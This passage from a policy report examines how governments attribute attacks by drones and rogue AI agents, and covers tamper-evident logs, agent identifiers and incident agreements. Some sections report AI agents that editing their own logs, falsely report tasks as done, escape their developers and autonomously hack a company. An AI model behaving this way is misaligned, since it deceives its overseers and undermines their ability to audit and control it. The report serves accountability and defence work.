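Waiting for near-certainty before responding can also be a mistake. Baliga and colleagues show that a defender who seeks too much certainty can weaken deterrence. Suppose that after each attack the port is 85 per cent sure that its neighbour is guilty. Its threshold for responding is 0.8, so it always responds. A new forensic test then makes it 99 per cent sure in 64 cases out of 100, but only 60 per cent sure in the other 36. The port now punishes an innocent neighbour much less often. However, it does nothing in those 36 cases, and the neighbour is guilty in about 22 of them, so a guilty neighbour now escapes about a quarter of the time. A milder response to the doubtful cases would reduce this problem.

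### RAND's exercise with an unknown attacker

Players in RAND's crisis exercise faced a more complicated choice than whether to accuse or stay silent. As the US president's advisers, they had to respond to a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. At first, nobody told them who was responsible.

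RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Of the 50 players across the four groups, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Players said an attack by China would be an act of war requiring an assertive response to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If the culprit was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. They regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

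In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that had already mobilised against China would then have been threatening a partner it badly needed. Wrongly accusing a country in such a crisis can mean losing its help.

The players wanted the government to be able to identify an AI agent's origin or owner quickly, and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Many thought this might require help from AI companies, which have much of the expertise. They also asked for secure communications, backups for essential services, a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, and a way to shut down selected machines and infrastructure.

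The exercise is useful evidence of what American officials and analysts would want to know, but much weaker evidence of how a real crisis would unfold. The groups were small, each session lasted only two hours, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. The designers also chose the culprit and told the players who it was, while real investigators might still disagree a year later. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise could not test whether China would have cooperated. It also could not show whether the capabilities the players requested would work.

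CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a newer game that did include an opponent. On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives defended American transport networks during an imagined crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. It began by disrupting West Coast ports for roughly three to five days. CSIS argues that the attacker benefits from the delay while American leaders work out whether Beijing is sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one. Knowing which country is responsible does not answer that question. But an agent trained on past operations may not accurately predict what China would do next.

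### What a government can do before it accuses anyone

Some measures make sense whoever was responsible. RAND's players called them "no-regret" options and gave examples such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised. The port could move some of its fuel elsewhere, improve its radar coverage and change the passwords on its pump controls. These steps also make it safer to wait for better evidence, because another attack would do less damage.

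Diplomats have similar options. A 2016 paper by the Presidency of the Council of the European Union calls several diplomatic responses to cyber operations "attribution-neutral" because a government can use them to express concern without accusing another state.

The port could also privately ask its neighbour for the drones' logs and give it a chance to admit an accident without public humiliation. The Council of the European Union's *Revised Implementing Guidelines of the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox* (2023) favour dialogue and similar steps, particularly when hackers have used a state's territory. Under the guidelines, telling a state about such an attack does not imply that the state is responsible for it. However, a private approach gives a guilty state time to destroy evidence and prepare its story.

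### Ways of making an accusation

A public accusation can be more or less specific. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 public attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan. They found seven levels of detail, from naming individuals who work for a particular state body to giving only the label that researchers use for a hacking group. Finland's security service used the least specific level after a case of espionage against the Finnish parliament, naming APT31 but not China, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Charting of national attribution policies*.

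The port can use this flexibility to claim only what its evidence supports. Even when the probability of an ordered attack is 0.44, it can state that six of the neighbour's naval drones hit its terminal, because the neighbour has admitted owning them. It can also demand an explanation and compensation without alleging that anyone ordered the attack.

Rogue models make it more important to word an accusation precisely. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) reproduces the researcher Jason Healey's ten-category scale of state responsibility, which ranges from attacks that a state helps to stop to those that its own forces and proxies carry out together. One category covers members of a state's cyber forces who are out of control, but none specifically covers an AI model that acts without orders. A government that blames a state laboratory for an escaped model should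 therefore say whether it is alleging intent, carelessness or only ownership.

Governments also differ in how much proof they offer. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out that when US agencies publicly blamed Russia in October 2016 for hacking the Democratic National Committee, their joint statement provided no evidence. An indictment usually gives far more detail. Keitner, in *Attribution by Indictment*, counts more than a dozen US indictments since 2014 that implicate China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in hacking, ten of them from 2018. But prosecutors may never have to prove these allegations, because the defendants are often out of reach.

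Governments increasingly make accusations jointly. An accusation by ten countries is harder to dismiss as one government's grudge, and it may prepare the way for joint sanctions. But it isn't necessarily based on more evidence, since all ten could be relying on the same intercepted message. Rupp and Paulus found that states sometimes back another country's accusation without making their own assessment. A joint statement would be more informative if each government said whether it had examined the evidence itself.

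Unlike a verbal accusation, sanctions can freeze the money of a named person or company, so the port would need good evidence against each target, not just against the neighbouring state. A drone manufacturer, for example, may have had nothing to do with how the navy used its product.

Whether naming an attacker works depends on the aim. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that public disclosures had failed to deter similar behaviour. The groups did pause their operations, however, which suggests that exposure caused them some trouble. Egloff and Smeets add that an attacker loses more when a government exposes expensive secret tools than when it exposes tools that anyone can get. Exposure may therefore do little harm to an attacker whose AI agents use free software and can rewrite their malware in hours.

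### Saying how sure the investigators are

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for analysts in US intelligence agencies, attaches percentages to common words. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 per cent. An ordered attack on the port would be "very likely" at a probability of 0.86 but "unlikely" at 0.44, even though it would still be the most probable of the three explanations. A minister who saw only the word "unlikely" might wrongly conclude that the investigators favoured an accident, so the investigators should report the probability of each explanation.

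Likelihood is different from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. In the drone example, investigators might judge it very likely that the attack was ordered but have low confidence in that judgement, because a new estimate of how easily the navy could fake its logs might halve the figure. ODNI tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers may confuse them.

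"High confidence" has no fixed meaning. The US National Intelligence University notes that the standards never defined confidence levels. Most agencies agreed to use high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. Public accusations often omit confidence levels or likelihoods, and Rupp and Paulus found them in only a few of their cases.

The ODNI standards also require analysts to consider plausible alternatives and to keep their judgements independent of any preferred policy. For the port, this suggests that investigators should estimate the probability of guilt and ministers should judge the harm that could come from acting or staying silent. If investigators raise their estimate because they want a strong response, the harm from silence is in effect counted twice, first in their estimate and again when ministers decide.

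### Showing proof without losing the source

If the port releases an intercepted call between naval officers, the navy will change its phones, and the port may fail to intercept the order for the next attack. Egloff and Smeets point out that disclosure can also help intelligence agencies, which may learn more by watching an exposed attacker try to repair the damage. But this works only if the agencies can still monitor the attacker.

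Some governments argue that they don't need to prove everything. CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre affiliated with NATO, quotes Estonia's view that attribution requires "not absolute certainty but what is reasonable". That is a fair standard for deciding what to believe, but outsiders who see none of the evidence can't judge whether a conclusion meets it. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency", in which governments explain their reasoning but withhold some information.

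The port could look for other evidence for the same conclusion, such as commercial satellite images, wreckage or a security company's report. It could publish that evidence and show the intercepted call only to trusted allies, who could say publicly that they had examined it. A neutral laboratory could inspect the drones' memory and publish the launch position and waypoints without revealing how the port monitors naval communications.

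The published evidence may support a narrower claim than the secret evidence. If waypoints show that the navy aimed the drones at the terminal, but only the intercepted call shows that a minister gave the order, the port can publicly accuse the navy and raise the minister's involvement in private. It would lose the chance to shame the minister, but it could keep listening to the calls.

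## Keeping records that make later attribution possible

The port would depend less on intercepted calls if the navy had kept a log of the drone's flight that outsiders could trust. Nobody can create such a log after an attack, so governments and companies have to decide beforehand what their machines should record and who else should hold a copy.

### What a useful log contains

| What to record | Armed drone | AI agent |
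|---|---|---|
| Software version | Flight software and target profile | Model, framework and settings |
| Instructions | Waypoints, permitted area and later commands | Standing rules, the task and every later message from people or other agents |
| Input | Camera images and navigation signals | Text, files and web pages that the model read |
| Actions | Turns, choice of target and firing | Each command or tool the agent used, and the result |
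| Human approvals | Who approved the launch and the strike, and what they saw | Who approved a step, and what the agent had told them |
| Times | A time for every entry | A time for every entry |
| Identity | Serial number, operator and commander | Account, operator and any agent that started this one |

The rows help investigators test different denials. They can check the instructions to see whether a model went beyond its orders, the input to see whether jamming or hidden text misled the machine, and the identity entries to see whether a thief was using it.

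*Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) gives a sample log for a small drone, in which entries point to the earlier event that caused them. An investigator can trace the engines' full throttle back through the flight controller and radio receiver to the pilot's start command. The sample also includes events that no technical system can log, such as the pilot's reason for taking off. A drone's log could not record a minister's spoken order to a naval captain either.

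AI agents may be able to edit their own logs. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. The agents could change any file in their workspace, including their instructions and daily logs. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Outsiders could also pose as an agent's owner. The logging program should therefore run where the agent cannot write to it and record the verified account behind each instruction, not just the display name.

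After the Hugging Face intrusion, Linch's *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* called for mandatory logging of untested models so that companies would catch incidents immediately. But OpenAI already had transcripts of its agents' work, and its staff had failed to act on earlier warnings. Logs help investigators afterwards even if nobody reads them at the time, but a company can use them to stop an attack only if someone reads them while it is happening.

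### A hash chain with three entries

An owner can use hashes to show that nobody has edited a log. In a hash chain, a computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:40 Launched on exercise route | None | 4f9a |
| 2 | 02:05 Operator sets new target: fuel terminal | 4f9a | c217 |
| 3 | 02:31 Warhead armed | c217 | 80de |

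Suppose the navy later changes entry 2 to "02:05 Contact lost". The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 6b3e, which no longer matches the c217 stored in entry 3. The navy can fix the mismatch by recalculating entry 3, but that changes the last hash from 80de. Anyone who noted 80de on the night will know that the log has changed. If nobody outside the navy noted it, they will have no earlier hash to compare, and all the hashes in the new chain will match.

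A four-character hash would be far too short in practice. It allows only 65,536 different values, so a computer could quickly find a false wording of entry 2 that also produced c217. A widely used type of hash has 64 characters, which makes such a search infeasible.

Even a valid hash chain can contain lies. If the operator typed "Contact lost" at 02:05 while steering the drone towards the terminal, the hashes would preserve the false entry. If the recorder never logged the new target, the chain would show no gap. The navy could also invent the whole log the next morning and calculate a valid chain for it.

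### Copies that the owner does not control

The navy could make its log more convincing by sending the latest hash every minute to an outside body, such as a neutral laboratory, which records when each hash arrives. This shows that the log up to that point already existed and was not invented the next morning. If the navy has to send a hash even when nothing happens, switching off the recorder leaves a visible gap.

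A dishonest owner could prepare two logs, one true and one innocent, send hashes of both and later produce whichever suited it. The outside body should therefore accept only one chain for each registered weapon. Someone who holds the hash of a short entry could also work out its contents by hashing thousands of likely sentences until one matched. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and revealing the number only with the log.

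Investigators need a second source, such as the port's radar, to expose entries that were false when they were made, because outside timestamps do not expose them. The timestamps still help, because the navy has to commit to a story before it learns what the radar recorded.

Records of an autonomous drone's flight are difficult to preserve because a drone that keeps radio silence cannot send hashes during the flight, and one that explodes will probably destroy its recorder. The navy could at least send a hash of the mission file before launch. If the drone then hit the terminal, a neutral examiner could check whether the file's route ended in the exercise area. The launcher would also need a protected record of which file it loaded, since the navy could otherwise register one file and use another.

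### Who would hold the records

Several proposals would create records of this kind for weapons, civilian drones or AI agents.

| Proposal | Who holds the record | Who may read it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon recorders | The state keeps the recordings; a treaty body keeps the hashes | The treaty body, when it investigates an attack | Equipment, inspections and some loss of secrecy |
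| Agent identifiers | The company running the agent, and the services it visits | Services see the identifier; authorities may obtain the user's name | Less privacy, and possible exclusion of people who run their own agents |
| Signed delegation | The user's login provider, and the services the agent visits | Those services, and investigators with legal authority | Setting permissions, answering prompts and being easier to track |
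| Remote ID for drones | The aviation authority holds the owner's details; nobody has to store the broadcasts | Anyone nearby can read a broadcast; authorities can look up the owner | Buying equipment and revealing the pilot's position |
| Register of models | A government office | Officials, and the public if the law allows | Paperwork and the risk of leaking trade secrets |

### Flight recorders for weapons

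The most developed scheme for weapons dates from 2013. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wanted to enforce a treaty that would ban most autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Inspectors could not reliably tell the two apart in advance, because the same drone might become autonomous with a change of software. The scheme instead checks, after an attack, whether a person ordered it:

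1. The control station records what the operator saw and did, including a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and commander.
2. A tamper-resistant "glass box", whose design is public, stores a hash of the recording and the time of the order.
3. The station sends these to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty body regularly collect the hashes, while the state keeps the recordings.
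5. If the body later doubts that a person controlled an attack, it asks for the recording and checks it against the hash.

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that the treaty body could check attacks chosen at random or respond to suspicious signs, such as a reaction too fast for a human. It would wait, perhaps for months, until the recording was no longer useful to the enemy. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, and sees political will as the main obstacle. For a weapon that destroys itself, the control station would store the data sent back before impact, which requires a working radio link.

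The scheme would be good at exposing a navy that ordered a strike and then blamed the machine. It would be less useful for identifying a real accident, because a weapon that fired without a matching order might have malfunctioned, or the navy might have used a banned autonomous mode. Altmann thinks a stolen database of hashes would contain no useful intelligence, but the number and times of the entries might show how busy a unit had been.

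Inspectors could also use hashes to detect changes to a weapon's approved software, as CSET's *AI Verification* suggests. A state could load different software after the inspectors leave, so the recorder should store a hash of the software at every launch. Similar recorders could be useful outside warfare. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposes a standard recorder for robots that work around people, partly to help explain accidents and near misses.

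### Identifiers and permissions for AI agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one run of an agent. The identifier could link to past incidents and to the agent that started the instance. In the paper's example, an agent makes scam calls through sub-agents that run on several providers' models. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police could probably do the same by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

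An attacker might alter an identifier on its way to a service, invent one, or attach someone else's genuine identifier to a malicious agent. Digital signatures can expose altered and invented identifiers, but preventing the misuse of a genuine one requires a secure link between the identifier and each message the agent sends. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too much on weak identifiers could lead to innocent users being accused, and so far they recommend only limited experiments.

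An identifier need not reveal the user's name to everyone. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare such an identifier to a car's number plate. Anyone can note the plate, but only authorised parties can look up the person or company behind it. A similar system for agents would protect users from strangers but not from a government that abuses its access.

Signed delegation also records what the user allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that uses three digital certificates. The first comes from a login provider and confirms who the user is, and the second describes the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. Many agents now log in as their users, so a website can't tell whether the user or the agent acted.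 *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both.

Such a permission could be evidence of intent. If the small software company in the neighbouring state had authorised its agent only to read the port's tide tables, an intrusion into the pump controls would look less like the company's plan, although a guilty company could issue a narrow permission to support a later denial. South and colleagues favour permissions that name particular files and services, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" is open to interpretation. They warn that people who receive too many approval requests start to accept them without reading them. A recorded approval is therefore weaker evidence if the user was approving hundreds of steps an hour.

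Parts of this already exist in commerce. Google's protocol for agent payments uses signed permissions tied by a hash to the contents of a transaction, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

Identifiers are more likely to help investigators trace the preparations for an attack than the intrusion itself. A hacker breaking into the port has no reason to present an identifier, and an agent on a private computer may not have one. But the attacker may need to rent servers, open accounts or make payments, and the companies that sell those services can refuse agents without identifiers. Attackers could still get around this by using stolen accounts.

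### Remote ID and registers of models

Remote ID is the closest thing civilian drones have to a number plate. The US rule requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifier, their position and speed, the time, and the position of the control station or take-off point. The EU has a similar requirement for many drones. People nearby can receive the signal on a phone, but only the authorities can connect the identifier to a name.

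The broadcasts help investigators only if somebody records them, and the US rule does not require a national archive. A network of receivers around airports and ports could have identified some of the hobby drones in Europe's wave of sightings, leaving fewer reports to explain. It would not have identified a hostile drone whose operator had switched off the signal or sent a false one. These rules generally do not cover military drones.

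Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a government register of large models in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). A register could store a contact at each developer and model fingerprints for later comparison. It would help less with open-weight models, because it would not list everyone who has downloaded them. A state could also leave its secret models out.

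### What the law requires now

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Companies that sell or use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for many systems until as late as December 2027, so investigators may not find such logs yet. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not require the neighbour's navy or its state laboratory to keep such logs.

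Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both reporting duties depend on how the law defines an incident. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, for example, but not every break-in by an escaped agent. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so a foreign victim might never see one.

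The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for auditable methods and documentation. The directive is an internal policy and gives a foreign victim no right to see the log of a strike.

American companies may soon carry out government cyber operations too. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a presidential memorandum of August 2026 that creates a programme for companies, under federal control, to spy on and disrupt foreign cybercriminal groups. The memorandum does not rule out AI agents. Just Security argues for tamper-proof logs and reports to Congress whenever an agent exceeds its limits. Without such logs, the United States might struggle to show that a company's agent had hit a foreign port by mistake.

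No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons requires states to record their attacks. A UN expert group adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the group's draft text stating that responsibility cannot pass to machines. In November, after a week of talks in Geneva, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks work by consensus, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

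### Letting outsiders see the records

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

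An assessor who is already inside a company when an incident happens can see the records before anyone has a reason to change them. The reviewers of the Hugging Face intrusion arrived afterwards and could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. But the new arrangements are voluntary, and an assessor with a narrow scope may not see the relevant logs.

A state laboratory is unlikely to admit METR, but the country's parliament might be able to send someone. Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure. The committee could then privately question the staff who reviewed the decision. A false document is easy to write, but several people would find it hard to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. Malik and colleagues accept that nobody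 has tested this reasoning in such a setting. They examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notification today.

### An agreement on incidents

Governments can also agree in advance what to do when an autonomous system causes trouble. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The two navies had been harassing each other's ships and risking collisions. They agreed on rules for manoeuvring close to one another, banned simulated attacks on each other's ships, exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review problems.

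Because the 1972 rules relied on captains' judgement and an autonomous boat follows its software, a modern agreement would have to set out how such craft should behave when they meet, as well as how governments should communicate after an accident. For the port, the most useful rules would require the neighbour to warn it immediately after losing control of a drone, and to show the flight log to a neutral examiner within days. Without the second rule, a guilty state might use the agreement's official channel to make a false excuse.

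A channel does not guarantee that anyone will use it promptly. India and Pakistan already had a military hotline in 2022, yet India took two days to confirm that it had fired the missile.

The United States and China do not appear to have the dedicated channel for AI incidents that RAND's players wanted. The two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Older arrangements cover encounters between their ships and aircraft, but not an escaped AI agent. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that rival states monitor each other's advanced AI work, using tamper-evident records and a jointly run technical office. The article acknowledges that a country expecting a decisive lead in AI would have little reason to join.

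### If the attacker keeps no records

All these schemes face the objection that a state planning to deny an attack will not keep an honest log of it. The usual reply is that a missing log becomes suspicious once most states keep logs.

At present, investigators can infer little from a missing log. According to an article in Lawfare, a March 2021 UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence procurement agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way. A flight log might have settled the matter, but nobody was required to keep one.

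If logging and disclosure were the norm, a laboratory's refusal to release its logs would be stronger evidence of guilt. The state laboratory's refusal multiplied the odds of guilt by only 1.9, because half of honest laboratories would have refused too. If only one honest laboratory in ten would refuse, the same refusal would multiply the odds by 9.5. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt would rise to 90 per cent instead of 66.

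Guilty laboratories would respond by forging logs. If half of them handed over a convincing forgery, receiving a log would lower the probability of guilt only from 50 to about 36 per cent. If hashes held outside the laboratory limited successful forgery to one guilty laboratory in 20, a log would lower the probability to about 5 per cent. The norm therefore needs records that are hard to forge as well as widely kept.

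Counting a missing record against the owner would create a risk for honest owners, because a recorder can burn in an accident. An owner who had sent hashes of the mission file and software to an outside body before launch would still have those to show. Courts may be slower than investigators to draw conclusions from missing evidence. Many national courts can hold the destruction of evidence against a party, but the International Court of Justice drew no such conclusion when Britain withheld its naval orders in the Corfu Channel case. A treaty could state that an unexplained missing record counts against the owner.

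Asking a state for its logs works best when the state admits the machine was its own but blames a malfunction or a runaway model. It does little when the state denies owning the machine, because nobody expects a state to produce the logs of someone else's drone. As record-keeping spreads, a guilty state may therefore prefer to deny ownership, and investigators would again have to start with the wreckage, the accounts and the money.
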